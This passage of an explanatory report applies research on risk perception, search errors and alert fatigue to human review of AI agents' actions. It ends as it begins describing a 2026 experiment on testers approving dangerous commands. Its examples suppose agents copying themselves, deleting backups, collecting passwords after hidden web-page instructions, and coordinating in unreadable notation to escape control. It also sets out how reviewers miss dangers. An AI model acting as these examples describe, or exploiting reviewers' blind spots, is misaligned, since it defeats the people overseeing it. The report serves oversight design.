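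| Students | Wording | Risk of 1 in a million | Risk of 1 in 100,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | Plain | $71 | $194 | 2.7 |
| Chicago | Vivid | $133 | $241 | 1.8 |
| Harvard | Plain | $59 | $241 | 4.1 |
| Harvard | Vivid | $211 | $250 | 1.2 |

In both places, a tenfold rise in risk made proportionally less difference to people who had read the vivid description. The effect looks large at Harvard, but some groups there had as few as 13 students. In Chicago, chance could easily explain the difference between the ratios, and also the overall effect of vivid wording (*p* = 0.19).

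The Chicago figures don't look much like probability neglect. Vivid wording added $62 to the average offer at the lower risk and $47 at the higher one, while the tenfold rise in risk added more than $100 under either wording. Students seem to have offered a roughly fixed extra amount out of dread and otherwise responded to probability much as they did with the plainer wording. Some may also have taken "gruesome" to mean a worse cancer than average, which would be a good reason to pay more.

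Sunstein also cites findings about emotion more broadly. People offered to pay more for flight insurance against terrorism than for flight insurance against all causes, including terrorism. He interprets this as probability neglect, but the word "terrorism" could also have reminded people of a danger they had forgotten, making a loss seem more likely. In other studies, people reacted far more strongly to nuclear waste than to radon, a natural radioactive gas, when the risk was the same. The difference was about as large as the effect of a 4,000-fold change in risk. But people can blame a company for nuclear waste, so their stronger reaction may reflect anger rather than a clear mental picture of the danger.

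The direct evidence that vivid wording makes people neglect probability is therefore weak and inconsistent, though there is better evidence that dreaded outcomes have this effect. An oversight team may thus gain little from rewriting alerts in flat language if the reviewer already knows what a self-copying agent could do.

### Five alerts ranked by their worst outcome

A reviewer who thinks only about worst outcomes will first open the alert with the largest possible loss. The next table applies this rule to five alerts, including the self-copying agent and the exposed customer records from the earlier example. Reviewing each alert takes ten minutes and would prevent the whole loss.

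| Alert | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Rank by expected loss | Rank by worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent may be deleting backups | 0.05 | 120 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| A wrong setting may expose customer records | 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| A user may be planning an attack | 0.01 | 400 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| An agent may have published a password | 0.3 | 10 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| An agent may be copying itself elsewhere | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

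In twenty minutes, a reviewer who ranks by expected loss opens the first two alerts and averts 11 units of expected loss, while one who ranks by worst outcome opens the alerts about the self-copying agent and the possible attack and averts 5 units.

A reviewer can arrive at the second ranking without ignoring probability completely. Prospect theory also shrinks large losses by raising them to a power, which averaged 0.32 for money and 0.49 for side effects in the study by Suter and colleagues. Applying the study's average figures for side effects to the five alerts gives the same order as ranking by worst outcome. The average figures for money give the same order as expected loss, except that the password and the attack change places.

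The two accounts lead to different predictions when a probability is tiny. If the chance that the agent is copying itself were one in a million, a reviewer with the side-effect weights would put that alert last, but a reviewer using the worst-outcome rule would still open it first.

The example exaggerates the problem in one respect, because the worst dangers on this list are mostly the least likely. If the most severe alerts were also the most probable, both reviewers would review them in the same order. Nobody in these experiments reviewed alerts for a living, and the weights come from students thinking about harm to their own bodies, whereas a reviewer mostly deals with harm to other people.

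### When nobody knows the probability

Sunstein accepts that worst-case thinking is sometimes reasonable. When people can't assign probabilities, he writes, they "might do well to focus on the worst case". Finding out a probability also takes effort, so an individual may reasonably not try. He adds that experts and governments can do much better when the information exists.

Many AI failures are new enough for this defence to matter. Suppose a monitor reports that two agents are exchanging messages in a notation that nobody on the team can read. There are no past incidents to count. The messages might be harmless shorthand, or the agents might be coordinating to escape human control, which would cause a loss of 1,000 units.

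Worst-case thinking does little to help a team decide which new alert to open first. The team can imagine almost any unfamiliar behaviour ending in the same catastrophe, so these alerts rank equally. Even a dull alert about a wrong setting could rank as high, since the setting might let somebody steal the model.

The rule does give an answer about what to do next, but following it leads to large losses. If shutting down every agent in the company loses 20 units and reliably prevents the catastrophe, the worst outcome of a shutdown is a loss of 20, while the worst outcome of anything milder may still be a loss of 1,000. A team that follows the rule therefore shuts everything down. If it gets 60 such alerts in a year, it loses 1,200 units, more than it would have lost in the catastrophe.

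The team can do better without knowing the probability exactly. A shutdown is worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is above 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Pausing just the two agents might mean a loss of half a unit. If that would also stop the danger, it is worth doing at any probability above 1 in 2,000. The team only has to judge whether the probability is above or below these thresholds. When a step involves little loss and is easy to undo, acting will often be the better choice even if the team is very unsure of the probability.

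The team can usually find some evidence as well. If it finds 300 earlier exchanges in the same notation and none was dangerous, a standard rule of thumb puts the chance that the next one is dangerous below about 3 in 300, or 1%, with 95% confidence. That would rule out the shutdown but not the pause. This estimate holds only if the new exchange is like the old ones, which a team facing a new kind of failure has good reason to doubt.

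## Does dealing with one risk make people stop looking for others?

A team that pauses two suspicious agents may then feel less need to find out what the agents were doing. Elke Weber named this single-action bias, the tendency to take one protective step and then stop, although further steps are still worth taking. Unlike the finite pool of worry, which is about neglecting other threats, single-action bias can leave people exposed to the threat they acted on.

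### What the farmers did

The term comes from research on farmers in the American Midwest. *Perception and expectation of climate change* (Weber, 1998) examined how farmers saw the changing climate and what they did about it. Some farmers who worried about global warming changed how they grew crops, for example by irrigating. Others changed how they sold them, for example by fixing prices in advance on the futures market, and others lobbied the government for help. Weber later wrote that these farmers "hardly ever engaged in more than one of those actions".

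That account gives no counts, which makes the pattern hard to interpret. When each step is uncommon, most people who act will take only one, even without a bias. Suppose 10% of farmers take each of three steps, and taking one has no effect on taking another. About 27% of farmers will take at least one step, and 90% of those will take exactly one. If half of the farmers took each step, only 43% of those who acted would take exactly one. To show a bias, a researcher has to show that taking one step makes people less likely to take another.

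Hansen, Marx and Weber looked for such a link in Argentina in *The Role of Climate Perceptions, Expectations, and Forecasts in Farmer Decision Making* (2004). In the planting exercise that Weber also used as evidence for a finite pool of worry, 14 farmers rated how much attention they would give to four kinds of action: choosing crops, adjusting how they planted maize, selling the harvest and other farm management. If the bias affected their plans, farmers who intended to give one action more attention should have intended to give the others less. Hansen and colleagues found no significant negative correlation, either before or after the farmers saw a forecast of bad weather.

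With only 14 farmers, a correlation had to be about −0.53 or stronger to count as significant, so the exercise could easily have missed a moderate bias. The farmers also only said what they would do, and Hansen and colleagues suggest that the bias may appear only after people have acted and feel safer.

On their own farms, however, farmers who said they could store grain were less likely to report irrigating (*r* = −0.52) or having taken out crop insurance (*r* = −0.47). Weber's 2006 article cites both correlations as evidence for the bias but leaves out the result of the exercise.

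The irrigation result probably depends on two farmers. Only 8% of the farmers irrigated, and the published percentages suggest a sample of about two dozen. If 17 of 23 farmers had storage and the only two who irrigated were among the other six, the correlation would be exactly −0.52. If one of those two had also had storage, it would have been about −0.17.

The insurance result is puzzling. In the same report, 74% of the farmers had storage and 83% used crop insurance. With those shares, the correlation between yes-or-no answers about the two can't be lower than about −0.27, so the reported −0.47 must come from a different question or a smaller group. All of the farmers had also used futures contracts that season, so at least 57% used all three, which hardly suggests that farmers stop after taking one precaution.

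### Three reasons to stop

Even a solid negative correlation would not explain why people stop. Weber suggests that worry prompts people to act and fades as soon as they have done something, whether or not it was the most effective thing to do. The first step may also use up the time or money needed for a second. Or it may lower the risk enough that a second step isn't worth the effort, in which case stopping is rational.

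A researcher could tell these apart by changing one thing after the first step and seeing whether people take a second.

| What changes after the first step | If relief made them stop | If lack of time or money made them stop | If the lower risk made them stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| They get back the time or money they spent | Still stop | Take a second step | Still stop |
| A reminder revives their worry but tells them nothing new | Take a second step | Still stop | Still stop |
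| They learn that the danger is still large | Take a second step if the news worries them | Still stop | Take a second step |

The Argentine correlations can't separate the three explanations. Farmers who can store grain and wait for a better price may need insurance less, and those who have paid for storage may have no money left for irrigation.

### Does one green act reduce the next?

Research on environmental behaviour has tested more broadly whether one helpful act makes another less likely. *Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (Maki, Carrico and colleagues, 2019) combined studies of whether getting people to do one environmentally friendly thing changed whether they did another. The average effect was positive for what people intended to do (*d* = 0.17), but close to zero for what they actually did (*d* = −0.03) and for their support for environmental policies (*d*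 = −0.01).

If half of a comparison group would do a second good deed, an effect of 0.17 would raise that share to about 57%, and an effect of −0.03 would lower it to about 49%. People may therefore say they will do more after a first good deed, but on average they do about as much as they would have anyway.

This is good evidence against a strong general tendency to stop after one act. It is weaker evidence about the effect of relief from worry, since many people recycle or use less electricity out of habit or to save money, not because they feel threatened. An average near zero could also result from increases in some situations and decreases in others. Maki and colleagues found that one act was most likely to encourage another when the two were similar and when the researchers had appealed to people's own reasons for acting.

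The difference between intention and behaviour could matter to an oversight team. If a reviewer closes a case with a note to look into the cause next week, the note is weak evidence that anyone will look, even if the reviewer means it.

### Missing the second abnormality

Reading an X-ray is closer to reviewing an alert, because the reader has to decide when to stop looking. Radiologists who find one abnormality in an image are more likely to miss another, an effect known as satisfaction of search. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1990) tested this in *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology* by adding an artificial lump to X-rays that already contained a real abnormality. Readers detected the real abnormality less accurately when the lump was there. In their review of the research, *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) report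 that such misses can make up to a third of certain kinds of reading error.

Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, built a version of the task that people without medical training could do. The participants, 60 members of the public and 18 radiologists, searched pictures of forests for half-transparent faces. Some faces stood out and others blended into the leaves. Each scene had three versions, with an easy face, a hard face or both, and each participant saw only one of them. The hard face was identical whether or not the easy one was there.

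| Group | Missed the hard face when it was alone | Missed it when an easy face was also there |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 41.7% | 51.9% |
| Radiologists | 31.5% | 50.0% |

The radiologists missed fewer hard faces when a hard face appeared alone, but nearly all of that advantage disappeared when an easy face was also present. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only 18 radiologists and each saw six scenes of each kind.

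These figures include scenes in which people found the hard face first. To learn what happens after people find the easy face, one would like to look only at scenes where they found it first, but this creates a bias. It removes scenes where the hard face happened to be easy to spot, so people would seem to do worse even if finding the easy face had no effect. Hollingworth and colleagues used a correction that gives the detection rate to expect if there were no effect:

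*expected rate = ab / (ab + 1 − a)*

Here *a* is the share of hard faces that people find when the hard face is the only one in the scene, and *b* is the share of scenes in which people find the easy face first, among those where they find both. For the public, *a* was 0.583 and *b* was about 0.88, which gives an expected rate of about 55%, but the actual rate was 46%. For radiologists, the expected rate was 66% and the actual rate was 47%. Both groups fell below the expected rate, so the effect is real, at least in this task.

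### Do searchers give up too soon?

The name "satisfaction of search" comes from the idea that readers feel satisfied with their first finding and stop looking. Hollingworth and colleagues found some support for this. When members of the public missed a hard face, they had searched for an average of 16.5 seconds if it was alone and 12.8 seconds if they had found an easy face first, not counting the time they spent reporting the easy face. People who kept looking longer after a first find also tended to show a smaller effect (*r* = −0.32), but this explains only about a tenth of the variation between people.

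Stopping sooner may have been partly sensible, because searching on was less likely to turn up a hard face after finding an easy one. A hard face appeared in 12 of the 36 scenes with an easy face and 12 of the 24 without one. Suppose a full search misses 41.7% of hard faces, as the public did when these were alone. Among scenes where the search has found no hard face, one would still be hidden in about 17% of those with an easy face and 29% of those without. Nobody told participants how common each kind of scene was, but they may have picked this up as they went along. This explanation also fits an experiment described by Adamo and colleagues, in which people who expected a second target searched longer after finding the first.

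Lack of time doesn't explain much of the effect among the public, who used an average of 18.6 of their 30 seconds per scene. It could explain more of the effect among the radiologists, who used 26.9 seconds.

Earlier research gave less support to the idea that people stop too soon. Weber cites a 1991 study led by Kevin Berbaum as an example of radiologists halting their search after finding one lesion. But according to Hollingworth and colleagues, that study found no significant difference in how long radiologists spent on X-rays with one abnormality and with two, even though they missed more real abnormalities when an artificial lump had been added. Total time can be misleading, however. In a later study of chest scans, which show the body in slices, readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices with an added lump and 12 seconds less on the rest, so they cut the rest of the search short even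 though their total time fell by only about 3 seconds.

### Looking at the danger without seeing it

Adamo and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which radiologists had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. In simpler laboratory displays, people had looked at about half of the targets they missed. Searching for longer would not necessarily help someone who has already looked at the problem and missed it.

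People may miss a second target because, after finding the first, they look for others like it. In a simulated baggage check, searchers missed a second target less often when it resembled the first, and least often when the two were identical. They still missed some identical targets, so this can't be the only reason.

Another explanation is that the first target takes up attention and memory. In laboratory searches, people missed fewer second targets if the first disappeared once they had found it. In a related experiment, the search ended as soon as people found the first target, and the same display came back a few trials later with that target removed. People then found the remaining target as often as if it had been the only one from the start.

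Finding one abnormality can also make readers more reluctant to report others. *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* (2015) describes a test in which 20 radiologists read 64 digital X-rays with and without an added lump. According to Adamo and colleagues, readers in the older film studies who saw the added lump caught fewer of the other abnormalities but raised as many false alarms as they did without it. In later studies with digital images, readers tended to raise fewer false alarms too. This suggests that they set a higher threshold for calling something abnormal, whereas the older pattern looks like a loss of ability.

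*Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search* (2007) tested whether computer prompts would reduce the effect in 16 people reading 57 chest X-rays. Adamo and colleagues report that the prompts made no difference. Injecting a dye that makes some areas of an X-ray stand out made readers more likely to miss a second abnormality, perhaps because it drew their attention away from the other areas.

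### Patching the flaw and closing the case

Suppose an agent is assigned to speed up a nightly sales report. An alert shows that it has opened a file of another department's passwords, which it could read only because a setting was wrong. The oversight team corrects the setting and changes the passwords. Both fixes are worth making, but the team closes the case after 40 minutes without anyone asking why the agent went looking for passwords.

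The model may have needed a database that nobody had given it access to. It may have read a web page with hidden instructions telling it to collect passwords. Or its training may have taught it to get around any restriction that blocks a task. The patch fixes none of these causes. If the instructions came from a web page, an attacker is still trying to get in, and if the behavior came from training, other copies of the model may be doing the same thing where nobody is monitoring them.

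Whether the team should have kept investigating depends on what else was in the queue. Suppose there is a probability *p* that the agent's training is at fault, that this would cause a loss of 200 units, and that reading the agent's log for ten minutes would prevent half of that loss. Reading the log then averts an expected 10*p* units per minute. If handling the next alert, about exposed customer records, averts 0.5 units per minute, the log should come first when *p* is above 5%. If finding the cause would take four hours instead, the customer records should come first whatever *p* is. The team could then leave the case open for someone else, since people would take a closed case to mean that there is nothing left to find.

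The tendency to look for more problems of the same type is probably the closest match to this case. A team that has just corrected a wrong setting will naturally check for other wrong settings, which is useful but won't explain the agent's behaviour. The comparison is still loose. *How did I miss that?* notes that the second target in satisfaction-of-search studies is usually the same type as the first, such as another fracture, and distinguishes such targets from incidental findings, such as a cancer in an image that a radiologist is checking for pneumonia. The agent's motive is more like an incidental finding, because the team was looking for a security hole. Participants in the forest experiment knew they were looking for faces, so their miss rates are weak evidence of how often a team would overlook a cause it wasn't looking for.

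Limited attention may also explain why the team closes the case, since it has just spent 40 minutes thinking about settings and passwords. If the result of the experiment in which a display returned without its first target applies here, someone who reads the log after the setting is fixed might notice the agent's motive more easily. But the laboratory searches lasted only seconds, and participants didn't have to repair what they found.

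Relief from worry has the least evidence. The farm data are too limited to show it, the environmental studies mostly concern actions that aren't motivated by fear, and the search experiments measured time and accuracy but not worry. It could still be important in oversight, where some alerts are frightening and fixing a flaw gives the team something to feel good about.

If a team's records show that reviewers close cases just as quickly on quiet shifts as on busy ones, lack of time is probably not why they stop looking. The team could also ask reviewers to write down, before closing a case, how likely the same cause is to produce another incident. Reviewers who write 20% and close the case anyway, on a quiet shift, don't believe that the danger has passed. If they write 1% but one in five of these causes leads to another incident, stopping makes sense given their estimate, but the estimate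 is too low. They would then need better information about which problems come back, and telling them to stay worried would do little good.

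## What happens to detection when alerts multiply?

When a reviewer has 200 alerts waiting, people usually call the problem alert fatigue. This is different from the problem of a reviewer who closes a case early on a quiet shift. Alert fatigue has at least four possible causes: there may be too many alerts for the time available, the same alert may keep coming back, most alerts may be false, or real danger may be so rare that reviewers stop expecting it.

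All four causes can make people miss more dangers, either by making them less able to detect danger or by raising their threshold for calling something dangerous. A higher threshold also reduces false alarms, so a team can partly tell which has happened by comparing its misses with its false alarms. The table lists the most likely effect of each cause and a matching remedy.

| Cause | Likely effect on reviewers | Remedy that fits |
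|---|---|---|
| Too many alerts for the time | They leave alerts unopened or rush them, which lowers ability | Fewer alerts or more reviewers |
| The same alert repeated | They reuse their earlier answer | Show it again only if something has changed |
| Most alerts are false | Their threshold for responding rises | A more accurate monitor, or more context with each alert |
| Real danger is rare | Their threshold rises, and their attention may drift | Give misses more weight, or make the work less monotonous |

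### Hospital alarms and the deaths linked to them

Some of the most careful counts come from hospitals. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every bedside monitor alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors at 77 beds produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most only displayed a message, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day. At that rate, a nurse looking after two patients would hear one about every four minutes.

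Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 of the alarms about abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. Even among 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. On ordinary children's wards, as few as 1% of alarms may be clinically important, according to *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019).

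The Joint Commission's *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013) describes a man in intensive care whose monitor signalled a racing heart and falling oxygen. Staff did not respond for an hour, by which time he had stopped breathing, and he later died. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, had received reports of 98 alarm-related events in three and a half years, 80 of which ended in death.

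It names alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor, but hospitals report these events voluntarily, so the figures can't show how often they happen. In 36 of the events, someone had wrongly turned an alarm off, which may well have been due to fatigue from repeated false alarms. But in 25, staff couldn't hear the alarm everywhere they needed to, which is a different problem. The reports also don't show how many deaths hospitals would have prevented by reducing the number of alarms. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that there is little evidence on how closely fatigue follows the number of alarms, and no agreed way to measure fatigue.

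### More alerts, or the same one again

Doctors also get written alerts when they open a patient's record or prescribe a drug. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York. The records covered 1.27 million reminders (for example, that a patient was due for a vaccine) and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

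Clinicians who got more reminders per visit were more likely to ignore them, as were those who got more repeats (the same reminder about the same patient within a year). Clinicians who saw more patients were no more likely to ignore reminders.

| Difference between clinicians | Difference in share of reminders accepted | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 more visits a year | +1% | 0% to +2% |
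| One more reminder per visit | −30% | −40% to −18% |
| Repeats make up 5 percentage points more of all reminders | −10% | −14% to −5% |
| One more drug warning per visit | +91% | +39% to +164% |

The last row doesn't fit a simple account of overload. Ancker and colleagues suggest that it may reflect differences between patients, such as how many drugs they take. If so, those differences could also explain part of the other results.

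Lack of time, rather than a loss of interest, could explain most of the 30% drop. The median clinician got 3.2 reminders per visit. If clinicians had time to act on only a fixed number per visit, going from 3.2 reminders to 4.2 would lower the share they accepted by 24%, which is within the confidence interval for the drop.

Clinicians may override repeated reminders simply because their first decision still applies. Those who had overridden a reminder the first time overrode later copies 88% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had accepted it. A doctor who decided in January that a patient didn't need a test may have no reason to decide differently in March.

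Ancker and colleagues also tested whether people become numb to an alert over time. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of the six new reminders they followed. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. But six reminders is a small sample, and in an earlier study they cite, the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

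Nobody checked whether each override was a mistake, and many overrides are correct. The study therefore can't show whether extra reminders made clinicians worse at picking out the useful ones or only less willing to accept any.

An oversight team would face the same problem with an agent whose nightly backup always triggers an alert. A reviewer who allowed the backup on Monday will probably allow it on Thursday, and may not notice that the agent is now sending the copy to a new address.

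### How false alarms change the response to the next one

In experiments published in 1984, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened volunteers with electric shocks and then called the threat off. When he threatened them again, they reacted with less fear. *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* cites psychology experiments in which people exposed to many false alarms quickly learned to ignore alarms or respond more slowly.

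Researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means getting on with other work when it is silent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether the two are separate, so that false alarms would weaken only compliance and missed dangers only reliance. They found that false alarms weakened both, while misses weakened only reliance.

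*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, also by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, compared four groups of people flying simulated drones. One group had a warning system that was always right about equipment faults, and another had none. The other two had systems that were right 60% of the time, one prone to false alarms and the other to misses. In drone simulations of this kind, false alarms went with poorer handling of equipment faults, while misses went with poorer performance on the pilots' other tasks.

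False alerts could therefore lead reviewers to respond more slowly to alerts and to start checking sessions that the monitor hasn't flagged. These extra checks take time away from the alert queue, though they may catch dangers that the monitor missed.

Removing poor alerts can look more effective than it is. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital discontinued irrelevant drug alerts. The rate could have fallen this much without pharmacists paying more attention to the remaining alerts. Suppose they had been accepting 7 of every 100 alerts, and the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode. They would then accept 7 of the remaining 50, which is an override rate of 86%.

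### What security analysts say about false alarms

Analysts in security operations centres, who watch computer networks for intruders, may have the existing job most like AI oversight. *Cry Wolf* (2020) reports that intrusion detection systems often have false alarm rates above 95%, but that few experiments have measured analysts' performance. Much of the evidence therefore comes from analysts' own accounts.

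Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security staff and interviewed 21 from seven centres. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The 99% in the title is one interviewee's estimate. An earlier study found that analysts did not consider false positives a significant problem.

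Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a false alarm. Interviewees said that many of the alarms they dismissed were benign triggers, where the tool correctly detected something that had a legitimate explanation. For example, it might report an outdated version of Java that the company had chosen to keep. Other alarms were errors. One client sold a product called a drop table, which is also the name of a database command for deleting data, and every sale set off an alarm for an attack.

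In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues counted these categories among the 115 million alerts that one centre received over four years, at a rate of between 24,000 and 134,000 a day. Only 0.01% of the alerts were associated with successful attacks, while 49% were benign triggers and 27% were failed attacks, so tool errors can account for at most about a quarter.

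Newer surveys report the same complaint but come from a company that sells detection tools. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a 2023 Vectra AI survey in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them and considered 83% false. Dark Reading's *SOC Teams* describes a Vectra survey in which staff said that real threats slipped through because of false positives. Neither survey measured how many threats the teams missed.

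Analysts may still be good at recognising threats. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) found that analysts often identified true threats correctly but struggled to give accurate, evidence-based reasons for their decisions. That would make it hard for a colleague to check why an analyst had dismissed an alarm.

In AI oversight, errors and benign triggers need different remedies. If an agent reads a password file because its task requires it, a more accurate detector won't help, since the agent did read the file. The reviewer needs to know what the agent had permission to do.

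### When it is right to ignore an alarm

Ignoring an unreliable alarm may be sensible. Conklin and colleagues call it rational to conclude that a display is noise after a history of mostly false alarms, though disastrous when a real alarm arrives. The right choice depends on how much would be lost by missing a real alarm and on what else the person could do with the time.

Suppose a team gets 100 alerts of one kind, of which 10 are real, and can't tell which without opening them. The time needed to review one alert would avert 1 unit of loss if spent elsewhere, so reviewing all 100 gives up 100 units. If each real danger would cause a loss of 5 units, reviewing every alert averts only 50, so the team should ignore them. If each would cause a loss of 50 units, reviewing every alert averts 500, so the team should open them all.

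People may instead respond to alarms about as often as the alarms turn out to be real. Ancker and colleagues suggest that this tendency, called probability matching, could explain response rates. A reviewer who did this would open about 10 of the 100 alerts in either case. When each real danger would cause a loss of 50 units, the net benefit would be 40 units, compared with 400 from opening them all.

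A team can be right to ignore a type of alert today and become wrong later without noticing. A new version of a model might raise the share of these alerts that flag real dangers from 1 in 100 to 1 in 5. A team that opened none of them would not learn about the change from the queue. If it got 100 a day and opened 10 at random, it would expect to find two real dangers on the first day.

### Rare dangers are easier to miss

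Rarity and false alarms affect reviewers differently, even though they occur together in a queue where 4% of alerts are real and 96% are false. False alarms make reviewers distrust alerts and become less likely to respond, while rarity can make them miss a real problem even after they open the alert. Rarity also affects people who work without alarms, such as radiologists. They find only three or four cancers in every 1,000 women they screen, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

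Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images miss a far larger share of targets when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that making targets rarer raised miss rates from 10% to 30–40% in later studies. The effect also appears in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

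Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In each, people searched for targets that appeared in about half of the images and for targets that appeared in 30% or fewer, most often 2–5%. Rarity raised their threshold for reporting a target by 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14) but had no reliable effect on their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets (0.13, −0.11 to 0.37). Smaller studies tended to find larger threshold shifts, which may indicate publication bias, so the true shift is probably smaller than 1.8.

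A higher threshold for flagging cases can make reviewers more accurate overall even as they miss more dangerous cases. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of dangerous cases and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. In the bell-curve model, if the threshold rises until the reviewer misses 35% of dangerous cases, the share of harmless cases flagged falls to about 1.5%. The table applies these rates to 1,000 cases, 20 of them dangerous.

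| Threshold | Dangers missed | Harmless cases flagged | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 98 | 100 |
| Higher | 7 | 14 | 21 |

The higher threshold is better only if missing a danger is less than about 17 times as bad as flagging a harmless case. That will rarely be true when the danger is an attack or a stolen model.

In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, the threshold rose more when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. In some classification tasks without feedback, rarity had the opposite effect, and people began to include milder cases in the rare category.

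Oversight teams seldom learn whether an alert they dismissed was harmless. Laboratory studies that give constant feedback may therefore exaggerate how much the rarity of real problems raises a team's threshold for escalating an alert. A team could even begin to escalate behaviour it would once have allowed, although studies of visual search have not reliably found such a shift.

Attention may matter more than these results suggest. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about something else. When their minds had wandered, they missed more Ts and raised more false alarms, so they seemed less able to tell whether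 a T was there.

Once Dewis and colleagues accounted for mind wandering, rarity itself explained little of the difference in accuracy. They still concluded that rarity probably has some direct effect, because not all of their analyses agreed. Participants got no feedback, which may have kept their thresholds from rising and so increased the share of misses explained by mind wandering.

If rarity mainly raises the threshold, remedies that lower the threshold should produce more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people miss fewer rare targets, and they also increased false alarms. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards for different targets helped people detect rare ones more quickly and accurately, but a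 target's frequency still had a stronger effect than its reward.

### The end of a long watch

Attention can also decline over time. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals. He had volunteers watch a pointer move in steps around a blank dial for two hours and report the rare steps that were twice the usual length. They caught about 85% of these in the first half hour and about 75% in the second, with little decline after that.

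These results don't mean that reviewers need to stop after half an hour. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that signals in such experiments are brief, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. An alert also stays in the queue, so a reviewer whose attention lapses for a minute can return to it. Someone watching an agent's actions scroll past is more like one of Mackworth's volunteers.

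Evidence from real shifts is harder to interpret. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) describes a study in children's hospitals in which nurses' responses to alarms depended partly on how long they had been working. Nurses may respond differently late in a shift because they are tired, but also because they have learned which children set off their monitors by moving. Ancker and colleagues found that busier clinicians were no more likely to ignore reminders, but this doesn't settle the question because they measured visits per year rather than hours into a shift.

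### Does a frightening alert narrow attention?

Almost all of this evidence concerns monotonous alerts. Few people would be frightened by a letter T, a vaccine reminder or an outdated version of Java. Hospital alarms can signal an emergency, but most don't, and staff hear them all day.

Fear might help detection by stopping a reviewer's mind from wandering, but it might also harm detection by fixing the reviewer's attention on the frightening alert. Conklin and colleagues, summarising earlier research, write that acute stress narrows attention and impairs working memory and judgment, while moderate stress can improve performance. Their paper proposes an alert system for submarines but does not test it on people.

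Experiments in which people do two tasks at once show this narrowing. In 1971, Gershon Weltman and colleagues tested volunteers in a pressure chamber who believed they were undergoing a simulated 60-foot dive. The volunteers did a central task about as well as a comparison group but noticed fewer lights at the edge of their vision. Similarly, a frightening alert could become a reviewer's central task, leaving the reviewer less likely to notice the rest of the queue. The comparison is rough because failing to see a light is different from failing to choose the right alert.

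Stress may also interact with the other causes of missed alerts. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, a paper on searches for explosives, notes that researchers have rarely studied how expectations about rare targets affect people who must be fast and accurate under stress.

The effect of a frightening alert probably also changes with repetition. If Breznitz's result applies to reviewers, their first alert about a self-copying agent may distract them from everything else, so they would miss more of the less vivid dangers. By the thirtieth false alert, they may hardly worry and would be more likely to miss an agent that really was copying itself.

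## How well do people review AI agents' actions in practice?

Most research on alert fatigue comes from hospitals, security centres and laboratory searches. Since 2025, researchers have also measured how people review the actions and code of AI agents. Participants are mostly developers, paid testers or volunteers, not members of an oversight team, but they make a similar decision about whether to let an agent go ahead. In the largest experiment, participants approved about six out of seven clearly dangerous commands.

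### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic published that experiment in August 2026. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experiment replaced the command shown in one ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no harm.

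The testers blocked the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%). The automated check that Claude Code now uses by default blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The table combines the two sets of decisions.

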